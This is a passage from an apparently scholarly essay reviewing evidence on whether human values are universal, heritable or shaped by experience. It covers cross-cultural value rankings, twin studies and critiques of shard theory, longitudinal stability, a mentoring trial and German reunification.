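| Power | 10 | 10 | 10 |

To see whether individual nations followed this pattern, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the others. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the adult samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Among the 13 adult samples, Chile had the lowest correlation, at 0.80.

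The main exceptions were in Africa. In all the samples of black African teachers and students, conformity had the highest average rating and self-direction was unusually low. African student samples had a mean correlation of only 0.73 with the worldwide average, but 0.94 with one another, so they seem to share a different ranking. Students in Fiji and the Philippines also put conformity first. Some of these data are unreliable because answers in six samples (from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda) didn't clearly distinguish several of the values. The 13 adult samples can't be used to test whether black Africans rank values differently, because the only African one consisted of employed white South Africans.

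Groups can differ even when their average ratings are highly correlated. Teachers' and students' average ratings had a correlation of 0.93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. An average can also hide disagreement within a country.

Surveying teachers and students might make countries look more alike than they are, because both groups have more education than most people. In an analysis of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries, reported by LSE (2026), people with more education tended to have values closer to those common in Western societies. But the adult samples, which included factory workers in Shanghai, produced almost the same ranking, so schooling probably doesn't fully explain the similarity between countries.

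People everywhere may also say they value kindness because everyone approves of it. Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who try to make a good impression don't give systematically different answers. This is some evidence that the answers are sincere, but a person can sincerely value kindness and still rarely act on it. In Byrnes's terms, the ranking concerns people's values more than their desires.

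Schwartz and Bardi offer a tentative explanation based on what societies need. Families and other small groups depend on cooperation, so adults teach children early and often to be helpful and honest, which would explain why benevolence ranks first. Universalism matters most when people have to deal with strangers, and it can even threaten a group's solidarity during a conflict. Societies also need people to work and solve problems, and they have to allow their members some pleasure, or people would stop contributing.

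If this explanation is right, the ranking need not be innate. Every society has good reasons to teach cooperation, so even children with no inherited preference for kindness might grow up to put it first. Schwartz and Bardi think human nature matters too, but we can't tell from a common ranking how much it contributes.

### Whether the questions mean the same thing

Suppose people in one country give a question about security an average rating of 4.2, and people in another give it 4.7. People in the second country might care more about security, or the translated question might simply be easier to agree with. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Researchers usually test for this with a model of how people answer:

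$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a person's answer and $\eta$ is how much they really value security. The loading $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer depends on that value, $\tau$ is the baseline from which answers start, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- Configural invariance: the same questions belong to the same value in both groups.
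- Metric invariance: the loadings are also equal, so a given difference in the value has the same effect on answers in both groups.
- Scalar invariance: the baselines are equal as well, so people who value security equally give the same answers on average.

Suppose the loading is 0.8 in both countries, but the baseline is 1.0 in the first and 1.5 in the second. If everyone's true value is 4, the averages will be

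$$1.0 + 0.8 \times 4 = 4.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.5 + 0.8 \times 4 = 4.7$$

The whole difference comes from the question. Adding 0.5 to everyone's answers in one country doesn't change the correlations within that country, so researchers can still study how security relates to other values there.

*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers had to merge some neighbouring values in the European Social Survey's 21-question portrait survey, which left seven. These seven had metric invariance across countries but not scalar invariance, so comparing countries' averages may not be meaningful. The evidence for the circular arrangement of values is therefore stronger than that for a claim such as "Poles value security more than Germans do".

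Another weakness of the common ranking is that it compares answers to different questions within each country. Benevolence might come first partly because "honest", one of its items, sounds more attractive than "wealth", an item for power. To check this, Schwartz and Bardi repeatedly split the items for each value at random into two shorter surveys. The halves gave fairly similar results, with an average correlation of 0.82 after a correction for their length. Among 200 Israeli students, a very different questionnaire gave averages that correlated at 0.95 with those from the original. Wording probably doesn't explain the broad order, although it could explain the order of values with similar ratings.

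### What twins reveal about differences

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that research on twins counts against shard theory. He describes the theory as close to a "blank slate" view, in which everyone starts with the same few crude rewards and differences in values come from upbringing and culture. Yet researchers have found genetic influences on food preferences, moral intuitions, and political and religious views. They have also often found that growing up in the same home does little to make people more similar as adults.

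Heritability is the share of the differences between people in one population that goes with genetic differences. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in the same home. If $h^2$ is heritability and $c^2$ is the share of the differences that goes with the home, the correlations between twins should be

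$$r_{\text{identical}} = h^2 + c^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$$

Subtracting the second from the first and doubling the result gives

$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

If identical twins' ratings of tradition correlate at 0.40 and fraternal twins' at 0.22, heritability is $2 \times (0.40 - 0.22) = 0.36$. The shared home accounts for $0.40 - 0.36 = 0.04$ of the variance. The remaining 0.60 comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

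The result depends heavily on the method's assumptions. If 0.04 of the identical twins' correlation arises because people treat them more alike than fraternal twins, heritability falls to 0.28. If fraternal twins share 60% of the relevant genetic differences instead of half, which can happen when their parents resemble each other, the same correlations give a heritability of 0.45. The estimate is also sensitive to chance, because doubling the difference between the twin correlations doubles its sampling error. With 300 pairs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.65.

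This may be one reason why published heritability estimates vary so much. *Phenotypic, genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* gives estimates from 10.8% for power to 38% for conformity in 695 Australian twins. Of the ten values, only achievement was best explained by environmental factors. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins and estimated heritabilities of 29% to 47% for three broad groups of values, but found none for openness to change.

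*Beyond culture and the family*, a review of all the published twin studies of values, found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most studies and for most values. The significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the shared home had weaker effects. Genes therefore seem to contribute to differences in values, but how much is very uncertain.

Miller also cites a 2015 analysis of 2,748 publications on twins, in which heritability averaged 49% across 17,804 traits. Most of these traits weren't values, and the average for social values was only 29%.

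The most recent of these findings give experience a larger role. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) followed twins' political views over time. Genes influenced the twins' initial views but, according to PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, didn't seem to influence how those views changed. Shared experiences explained changes in their social views, while both shared and separate experiences contributed to changes in their economic views. This is a partial exception to Miller's claim that shared surroundings have little effect, though political views are narrower than Schwartz's values.

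Researchers can also look for genetic influences directly with a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many small genetic differences. Zacharopoulos and colleagues calculated one for neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and moodiness, in 81 students. The score's correlations with the ten values rose and fell in a wave around Schwartz's circle. In simulations, random numbers fitted a wave this well less than 1% of the time. However, the simulations drew each of the ten correlations independently. People who rate one value highly also tend to rate its neighbours highly, so even a meaningless score would probably produce something like a wave. The result is therefore weak evidence for a link between particular genes and values.

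### Why heritability doesn't settle the question

Heritability concerns differences between people, so a value that everyone holds equally could be completely innate and still have no measurable heritability. If everyone inherited an equally strong wish to avoid pain, for example, there would be no differences for genes to explain, and twin studies couldn't show where the wish came from.

Genes can also affect values through learning. A tall girl is more likely than her shorter classmate to do well at basketball and enjoy her coach's praise, so she may come to care a great deal about winning. Since height is heritable, caring about winning will be somewhat heritable too, even though it is learned from reward. *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure* (Fuentes and Bird, 2022) argues that heritability is only a correlation and doesn't measure the relative contributions of nature and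 nurture.

Twin studies also usually take place within one culture, so they can't show what that culture does to all its members. Imagine two countries in which the variance in how much people value tradition is 1, with a heritability of 0.36 in each. Now suppose that different schooling moves everyone in one country up by one point and everyone in the other down by one point. The heritability within each country will still be 0.36. But if the countries are the same size, the variance across both together is 2, and the genetic share is

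$$\frac{0.36}{2} = 0.18$$

A twin study in either country would completely miss the effect of the schools.

Pope replied to Miller that he already expected genes to explain about half of the differences between people in a typical trait, including values. He thinks shard theory is about how genes influence values, and that it probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. If one child inherits a stronger reward response to company than another, time on the same playground will help form different shards in each child.

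Miller's second argument is that the heritability of many traits rises with age. For intelligence, it is about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. He thinks shard theory predicts a fall, since experience accumulates with age. Byrnes finds the rise unsurprising because children have little control over their surroundings, while adults can look for friends, jobs and ideas that suit the drives they inherited. For instance, someone with an inherited inclination towards authoritarian politics might not show it until they hear an appealing argument for it.

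Miller also points out that genes influence the structure of the whole cortex, including the connections between its regions. He thinks this contradicts the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes replies that the assumption covers only the fine wiring, not the large-scale layout. His reply seems compatible with the brain scans Miller cites, but it leaves genes another way to influence values. If genes affect which patterns a part of the cortex learns easily, people could come to value different things even with identical reward circuits.

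These replies answer the charge that shard theory is incompatible with heritable values, but Miller's evidence is still a problem for some of the theory's examples. Pope and Turner suggest that people learn to obey and cooperate partly through rewards from their parents. If so, growing up with the same parents might make siblings' values more similar. But among 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents, the resemblance between parents and children was mainly genetic, and most differences between the children came from experiences that family members didn't share.

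Perhaps parents reward each child differently, or the same praise affects each child differently. Most parents might teach the same basic lessons, so that differences between homes matter little even though having a home matters enormously. These explanations are possible, but to test them, shard theory's supporters would need to measure the rewards that particular children receive. Miller's evidence makes it unlikely that people start with identical drives and differ only because of their experiences.

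### One nature, different values

Societies could differ in their values even if everyone had exactly the same inherited nature. One way this could happen is through what the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby call evoked culture, in which people with the same nature respond differently to different conditions. They compare people to identical jukeboxes, each built to choose a song according to the time and place. All the jukeboxes in Rio would play one song while those in Beijing played another, although none had copied its song from the jukeboxes around it.

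Human values might depend on conditions such as the level of disease or the supply of food. Suppose everyone inherits a rule that makes them more cautious about strangers where infections are common. People in a region with a lot of disease would then value conformity more and novelty less. If the infections disappeared, their values could change quickly, even though the inherited rule stayed the same.

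The idea that values respond to local conditions is testable if researchers first specify which conditions should produce which values and measure those conditions. Otherwise, almost any difference between two societies could be explained as a response to some difference in their surroundings. If the idea is right, the values of people who move to another region should gradually come to resemble those of their new neighbours, even if they never adopt their neighbours' customs. Infection might also affect values through teaching, if communities that suffered epidemics made strict rules and passed them on to their children.

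Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, gives another account of how shared needs can lead to different values. According to the theory, everyone needs autonomy (acting willingly), competence (being effective) and relatedness (being close to others). People who can't meet these needs may develop substitute goals. A boy who feels unloved at home, for example, might become preoccupied with money or fame because they seem to offer the approval he lacks. He would have the same need for closeness as other children but different values.

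In 2015, Beiwen Chen, Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues tested part of this theory with 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. They first checked that their questionnaire measured the needs equivalently in each country. People whose needs were satisfied reported greater well-being, and those whose needs were frustrated reported more distress. Each of the three needs contributed independently, and the effects were similar in all four countries.

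The effects were also about as strong in people with little desire to satisfy the needs as in people with a strong desire. This supports the theory, but it also shows that needs differ from values. If someone doesn't care about autonomy but is unhappy without it, autonomy affects their well-being without being one of their goals. So the result is evidence that people share conditions for well-being, but only indirect evidence that they share values. The study relies on self-reports, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether frustrated needs produce substitute goals.

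The idea of substitute goals fits Schwartz's observation that security and power, unlike most values, matter more to people when they are out of reach. He suggests that the psychologist Abraham Maslow's distinction between needs for growth and needs that arise from a lack could explain the difference. But a poor person who wants more money may simply need it, rather than want it as a substitute for something else.

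The low priority of self-direction in the African samples doesn't contradict self-determination theory either. Deci and Ryan define autonomy as agreeing with what one does, so a person who willingly follows their parents' wishes can still be autonomous. A society where people felt controlled and incompetent but were as happy as anyone else would be evidence against the theory.

### Values have moved further apart

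Between 1981 and 2022, countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions that the World Values Survey asked in every round, according to a 2024 analysis of answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. If people everywhere share the same nature, one might instead expect their values to become more alike as societies grow richer and have more contact with one another.

Countries diverged most on personal freedom and obedience. The spread between countries, measured by the standard deviation of their averages, grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for whether euthanasia is, and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

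The overall trend was much smaller than these examples suggest. When measured by how far each country's answers were from the worldwide middle, the divergence was statistically clear but slight. It also appeared in 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so changes in which countries took part don't explain it. In those 33 countries, though, values were no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike, so the 76 countries have not all moved apart from one another.

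Measurement invariance is a concern here too. Many of the questions whose answers diverged most belong to an index of "emancipative" values, which emphasise personal choice and freedom. *The Index of Emancipative Values* tests whether parts of this index work the same way across ten cultural zones, and uses a simulation to illustrate how measurement bias can vary between countries. If a question means something different in Pakistan than in Australia, the size of the gap between their answers at any one time is hard to interpret. A constant bias wouldn't make the gap grow, but a change in how people understand the question could.

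Divergence is compatible with Schwartz and Bardi's common ranking, partly because the two surveys ask about different things. Asking whether divorce is justifiable is more specific than asking how much a person values tradition, though the answers are probably related. In a European survey of more than 35,000 people in 2002 and 2003, those who gave more weight to tradition and conformity were less likely to agree that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, while those who gave more weight to universalism were more likely to agree. Growing disagreement about homosexuality might therefore reflect different priorities among the same ten values, different beliefs about what those values require, or both. Also, Schwartz and Bardi published their ranking in 2001, so it can't show whether the order has changed since.

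The divergence is harder to reconcile with a simple version of evoked culture, in which a single rule makes people more tolerant as they become richer. In both Canada and Hong Kong, income per person rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both places became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew by half. A shared rule could still explain this if it also responds to other conditions, or if values take a generation or more to catch up with wealth. But the difference might instead come from what parents, schools and governments in each place have taught, which would fit shard theory much better than evoked culture.

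## How far values change over a life

If parents, schools and governments teach people what to care about, their influence might end with childhood or continue throughout life. To find out, researchers repeatedly ask the same people about their values, sometimes for decades. The results can be read as evidence of stability or change, partly because "stable" has two meanings.

Suppose four people rate the importance of security at 25 and again at 45. Their answers might change in either of these ways:

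| | At 25 | At 45, if everyone shifts | At 45, if they trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| David | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Correlation with ratings at 25 | | 1 | −1 |

If four people rate how much they care about security, with David highest and Anna lowest, their scores can change over time in different ways. If everyone's score rises by one point, the average rises, but David still cares most and Anna least. Rank-order stability, the degree to which people keep their relative positions, is perfect even though all four have changed. If David and Anna trade scores instead, the average stays the same but their positions reverse. Researchers therefore need both the average and the correlation between earlier and later scores.

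### Why stable values can look unstable

People's answers also vary by chance. Someone might rate security 5 one day and 6 the next without having changed their mind. The reliability of a questionnaire is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people. If it is .70 in two surveys, the scores will correlate at only about .70 even if nobody's values have changed. To estimate the true correlation, one divides the observed one by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

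$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}} = \frac{.57}{\sqrt{.70 \times .70}} \approx .81$$

An observed correlation of .57 seems to show a lot of change, but .81 shows much less.

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reviews earlier research in which people's value scores correlated at .75 on average over six weeks and at .56 over one to two years. If people's values hardly change in six weeks, the six-week correlation is a rough measure of the scores' reliability. Dividing .56 by .75 to correct for measurement error then gives a correlation of about .75 over one to two years.

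This correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) gave 80,814 people a questionnaire with two questions for each value. A common measure of reliability, based on how closely people's answers to the questions for a value correlate, ranged from .29 for security to .79 for benevolence. But one security question is about being organised and the other is about stable government, so people might answer them differently even if they answer both carefully. Dividing an observed correlation of .47 by .29 would give 1.62, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. Errors can also make values look more stable than they are, for example if someone gives the same flattering answers every time.

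### Following people for decades

Researchers often combine Schwartz's values into four groups. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues tracked these groups of values in two long-running German surveys.

One survey began in 1985 with young people who supported the peace movement. The main analysis covers 242 of them, who answered questions about their values six times between 1999 and 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. The other survey represents the general population. From it, Smallenbroek and colleagues took 7,833 people of about the same generation who had lived in West Germany, with an average age of 21 in 1990 and 45 in 2016. (The abstract gives much larger samples of 1,209 and 19,566, but the second figure counts completed questionnaires, and the first probably does too.)

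The two surveys used different scales, so the table shows each change divided by the standard deviation of the answers in the first survey. The general population figures cover only people without a degree or similar qualification.

| Group | Values included | Peace activists, 28 to 46 | General population, 21 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | +0.19 | +0.31 |
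| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | +0.38 | +0.56 |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | −0.15 | −0.73 |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | 0 | −0.73 |

The activists' openness to change fell slightly in their thirties, then returned to its earlier level. In the general population, most of the change in all four groups came between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties. By the mid-forties, openness had stopped falling and conservation had begun to decline slightly.

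The figures for the general population need some care because they come from a survey of life goals rather than Schwartz's values. Conservation was measured by how important people considered having children and a happy relationship. Most people become more interested in having children between the ages of 21 and 35, which needn't mean they care more about tradition. But the activists' conservation scores also rose, and those were based on ratings of politeness, social order and respect for tradition. Only 22% of the general sample gave answers spanning the whole period.

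Smallenbroek and colleagues attribute a little over 40% of the variation in the activists' scores to changes within each person, and conclude that values aren't stable in adulthood. However, that share includes chance error and passing moods. Individual upward or downward trends explained only about 3% to 6% of the variation.

A rough calculation supports the view that most of the movement was temporary. Scores from consecutive surveys, three and a half years apart, correlated at about .6. If all the change between surveys had been lasting, the correlation would have fallen to about .36 after two intervals and .22 after three. The average over all pairs of surveys would then have been about .36. The actual average was probably close to .55 to .58, the share of variation that lay between people. People seem to have kept their relative positions almost as well over many years as over three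 and a half.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu studied a wider range of ages, following 10,860 adults in the Netherlands aged 25 to 70 for up to 11 years, though the average person answered only about three times. Universalism rose at all ages, by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or 0.23 over 11 years. Stimulation and achievement fell among younger adults but levelled off among older ones. Benevolence and conformity rose among younger adults and fell slightly among older ones, which contradicts the common belief that people care more about convention as they age.

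These are changes in relative importance, because the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. Suppose a woman rates kindness, safety and success 5 each, and ten years later lowers success to 2. Her adjusted scores change from 0, 0 and 0 to 1, 1 and −2. Kindness appears to have risen by a point, although she gave it the same rating both times.

Schwartz expects values to change with age, while Inglehart thinks people form them when young and mostly keep them. Following people over time should help settle this disagreement. In the Dutch panel, individuals' values changed somewhat at all ages, which counts against a strict version of Inglehart's view. It is less clear why older and younger people differ. A person's age is the current year minus their year of birth, so no statistical method can fully separate the effects of ageing, generation and historical events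 without further assumptions. Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most of the differences to age, while an earlier analysis of the same panel attributed them to generation.

Adolescents' values seem less settled. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 465 students four times between the ages of 15 and 18, using the version of Schwartz's theory with 19 values. Correlations between scores three years apart ranged from .30, for the freedom to choose one's own actions, to .56, for obeying rules. Power over other people and concern for nature became more important, while benevolence, excitement, pleasure and protecting one's public image became less important.

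Vecchione and colleagues also compared each student's whole ranking of values with their earlier one. The average correlation was .66, but it fell to .45 when they considered only how a student's ranking differed from the typical one. So part of the apparent stability in individual students came from priorities that most students shared. A boy who puts kindness near the top at both 15 and 18 may simply resemble most of his classmates at both ages.

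### What keeps a value in place

People seem to hold on to some values more firmly than others. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. Participants saw 21 sets of five values and chose the most and least important in each set. The researchers estimated the correlation between the two surveys separately for people who gave a value more importance and people who gave it less.

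The ordinary correlation for power over resources, such as money, was .57. But it was .92 around the 80th percentile, among people who cared about such power more than most, and .25 around the 20th. Lake and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 values were more stable among people who considered them more important. In contrast, people high and low on personality traits such as sociability were about equally stable in those traits.

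Lake and colleagues suggest that people act more often on the values that matter most to them, which strengthens those values. This resembles the idea in shard theory that shards can help preserve themselves. But the study measured only values and traits, so it can't show that acting on a value made it last.

Measurement error is another possible explanation, since people might answer carelessly about things that don't matter to them. Lake and colleagues reply that their method should produce the most error for values of middling importance, but stability mostly rose steadily with importance. This makes error less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out, because answers about unimportant values could be unreliable for other reasons.

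The main exceptions were benevolence and security, the most important values in the sample. People who rated them especially highly were no more stable than others. Lake and colleagues think social pressure leads almost everyone to act on these values, however much they care about them. So many people may also have rated them near the top that the scores couldn't distinguish strong from very strong commitment. Because the percentiles compare people with one another, the result doesn't quite show that each person's top values are the least likely to change.

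A poor fit between a person's values may also make those values more likely to change. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, measured how far each child's ratings departed from the pattern in Schwartz's circle. A child who rated both independence and conformity near the top, for example, would depart from it. Across 13 samples from seven cultural groups, with 7,126 children and adolescents, those whose values fitted the pattern less well at first tended to change more afterwards.

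The average correlations were between .29 and .40 when the researchers compared children with the pattern in their own sample, and between .15 and .20 when they used Schwartz's theoretical circle. Perhaps children gradually give up some conflicting goals because pursuing them all is uncomfortable or impractical. But a child who answered the first questionnaire almost at random and the next one properly would also appear to have badly organised values that then changed. Daniel and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism.

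### Values after a shock

Major events might change values that would otherwise stay fairly stable. The COVID-19 pandemic affected almost everyone at once, and several research groups had measured people's values before it began.

For *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch surveyed 1,328 German students in four rounds between January 2019 and January 2022. The students rated the importance of twelve values while working through a real decision in their lives. During the second lockdown, intellectual fulfilment and the environment became more important, while family and partners became less so. The researchers had predicted the change for family, because many students were stuck at home and probably had all the family contact they wanted. Most of the changes faded as the pandemic continued, though freedom and independence remained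 more important than before. Each round surveyed different students, so the study can't show whether any individual changed and then changed back.

Hannes and colleagues also review results from other countries, which don't follow one pattern. In Poland, personal security and caring for others became more important to people two weeks into the first lockdown, but were close to their earlier levels two weeks later. Australians gave more importance to conservation values during the pandemic. In Slovenia, all four groups of values fell and then recovered. Italians' average values didn't change between summer and November 2020, though some individuals' did. People's values also changed after the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, but returned to their earlier levels sometime between eleven days and five months afterwards.

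These temporary changes fit the idea that people give security more weight when it is under threat. A lasting change would be better evidence that an event had formed a new priority. But no comparable group lived through the same years without the pandemic, so it is hard to be sure that the pandemic caused even the lasting changes.

Lake and colleagues cite studies in which people's values changed after they moved to another country. But people usually choose to emigrate, and someone who has begun to care more about independence may be more likely to leave, so the move itself may not have caused the change. Hannes and colleagues cite research that also links changes in values to war, which people have less choice about. But war can change people's safety, their income and the people around them all at once, so it is difficult to tell which of these matters or whether the effect will last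 after the danger ends.

### A year with a mentor

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. *The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of Balu und Du ("Baloo and You"), a German programme that gives primary-school children a volunteer mentor, usually a university student. Mentor and child spend about one afternoon a week together for up to a year, doing things such as cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking.

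Researchers recruited 590 families in Cologne and Bonn with a low income, less education or a single parent. They chose 212 at random to be offered a mentor, and the other 378 served as the control group. The children were about eight years old. Those who got a mentor met them 23 times on average, for about 92 hours in total.

Kosse and colleagues combined three measures of children's prosociality, meaning their concern for and trust in other people. The children divided tokens, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and a child they didn't know. They also answered questions about whether people can be trusted, and mothers rated how considerate and helpful their children were.

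After the year of mentoring, children whose families had been offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group. Two years later the difference was still 0.22. The 0.27 includes the roughly one in four families who never got a mentor, so the effect on children who had one was larger, about 0.40. The offer also closed the gap with children from better-off families, which was 0.23 in the control group.

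Children in every group became more prosocial over the next two years, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. Without a control group, researchers might have credited the mentors with all of that growth.

Kosse and colleagues think the mentors worked partly as role models. Mentors scored more than a standard deviation higher on prosociality than the children's mothers, and the offer of a mentor raised prosociality most in children whose mothers scored low. Mentors and mothers hardly differed in patience or willingness to take risks, and mentoring had no effect on either trait in the children. This pattern fits the explanation well, but the researchers didn't randomly assign children to more or less generous mentors.

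The effects may last longer still. Abeler, Falk and Kosse found in *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty* (2025) that mentored children were more honest than the control group about four years after the programme ended. The children made a private prediction that had a one-in-six chance of being right, then reported whether it was. According to IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn, more than 60% said they had predicted correctly, so many must have been lying.

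These effects lasted, much as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner kept helping another player after its caregiver had left. But children have many other sources of reward. A child who has learned to share may get more praise from teachers and make kinder friends, which could keep the child sharing without any internal substitute for the mentor's approval.

The prosociality score includes trust in strangers, which is a belief about the world rather than a value, and a child who has met a reliable adult has some reason to trust strangers more. The mothers' ratings improved too little to rule out chance. The best evidence that the children's values changed comes from the tokens they gave to other children, who were strangers and couldn't return the favour.

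### Four decades under different governments

The division of Germany was a much larger, unplanned experiment. From 1949 to 1990, East Germans lived under communism and West Germans under capitalism. If the two populations had similar views beforehand, later differences should mostly reflect life under the two systems. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, used this comparison to study what people expect of the state.

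In surveys in 1997 and 2002, Germans said who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who were unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar West Germans to say this was mainly or entirely the state's job. The difference was greatest among older people, and older East Germans had lived under communism longest. This pattern supports the idea that living under communism changed their views. It also partly answers the objection that East and West already differed before the division, and that many people who disliked communism left before the border closed in 1961.

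The gap between East and West Germans narrowed by 4 to 7 points between 1997 and 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would close in one to two generations. That estimate now looks too optimistic, because by 2017 the gap was still significant for all five groups and had hardly narrowed for four of them since 2002. At that pace, East and West Germans would need nearly another century to agree about support for the sick.

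Most of the later narrowing between East and West Germans happened because younger people replaced older ones. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the two groups' views didn't move significantly closer after 2002. Among people born after reunification, those with a parent from the East were more likely to want the state to support families and old people, while being born in the East made no significant difference in itself. Parents therefore seem to have passed on some of their views, although the sample of young people was fairly small and the other three questions showed no clear effect.

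The surveys began seven years after reunification, so they can't separate the effects of life under communism from those of the unemployment and upheaval that followed it. Differences in regional unemployment explain only part of the gap. It is also debatable whether support for state pensions is a value at all. Someone who grew up with a state that provided for old people, and then watched private firms lay off their neighbours, might believe the state is more dependable. An East German and a West German could care equally about security in old age but disagree about how to get it.

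### Brief interventions

Small, temporary changes in values are much easier to produce than lasting ones. Hannes and colleagues describe a model by the psychologists Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin in which values change by two routes. On the automatic route, something in the surroundings, such as a poster, brings a value to mind without the person noticing. On the effortful route, the person deliberately reconsiders what matters to them, perhaps because someone has asked. One such experience should have only a short-term effect. Lasting change requires either frequent repetition or a single event important enough to make the person rethink their priorities.

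The evidence fits the claim that single prompts have brief effects, but it isn't very strong. The priming experiments by Maio and colleagues measured what people did soon afterwards, and many similar results have failed to replicate. Exercises that ask people to reflect on a value have a more plausible mechanism. Lake and colleagues mention interventions that made people value benevolence more, but they note that benevolence is one of the few values that don't become more stable as they become more important. A similar exercise might therefore not weaken, say, a businessman's strong attachment to wealth.

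The mentoring programme had the advantage of repetition, with 23 meetings instead of one, and it gave the children chances to practise what they were learning. However, the children were about eight, and nobody knows whether the same programme would have much effect on people aged fifty.

### What a change in priorities leaves open

People's priorities change in adulthood, but usually slowly and modestly. The changes are large enough to matter to a society, and the mentoring trial and German reunification provide good evidence that experience causes some of them. None of this directly shows that anyone's ground-level values have changed.

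Suppose a man rates success at work as very important at 28 and only fairly important at 46. He might have valued success for its own sake and come to care about it less. Or he might have always valued it as a way to keep his family safe, and now he has a secure job and has paid off his mortgage. Stigler and Becker could say that his tastes are the same and only the costs have changed. The questionnaire records how important success is to him but not why, and he may not know the reason himself.

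To find a change in a ground-level value, researchers would have to see someone's priorities change while their needs, circumstances and relevant beliefs stayed the same. The children's sharing comes closest, since both groups faced the same decisions about giving tokens to strangers. But the children without mentors weren't indifferent to others, and children in the whole sample gave away 39% of their tokens on average. The mentors may have strengthened an existing concern, or taught the children that sharing is what good people do.

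Stable priorities are equally hard to interpret. A woman who has had the same husband, job and friends for twenty years has probably been rewarded for much the same things throughout, so shard theory also predicts that her values will stay much the same. To tell whether such values would last in different surroundings, we would need to study people whose surroundings changed a lot through no choice of their own.

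These surveys also provide little evidence about the wish not to suffer, because it isn't one of Schwartz's ten values. Security and hedonism are related to it, but a person could come to care less about safety or pleasure and still want just as strongly not to suffer.

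## What fixed values would imply for theories of human goals

Researchers haven't settled whether people have basic values that experience can't change. The answer matters to anyone who tries to describe people's goals, infer them from behaviour or tell people they are mistaken about their own goals. Such fixed values might consist of the wish not to suffer and a few bodily needs. If none exist, experience has shaped every value a person holds.

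### Writing a person's goals as one function

The simplest utility function, $U(o)$, gives each outcome $o$ a single number, whatever the situation. It doesn't fit many of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants, who chose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. A function that includes the context $c$, $U(o, c)$, does fit them, because it can give the safe bet the higher number when people are choosing and the long shot the higher number when they are setting prices.

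But a function like this can fit any pattern of choices. Suppose a man chooses between tea and coffee in ten different situations. A function that ignores the situation allows only two patterns, always tea and always coffee, while one that includes it allows all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If he picks tea in the first nine situations, the simple function predicts tea in the tenth, but the flexible one still allows either drink.

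Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe another function that fits any behaviour perfectly. (They call it a reward function, but it represents the person's goals, not a signal in the brain.) It sets the worth of each action $a$ in situation $s$ to the logarithm of the probability $\pi$ that the person takes it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

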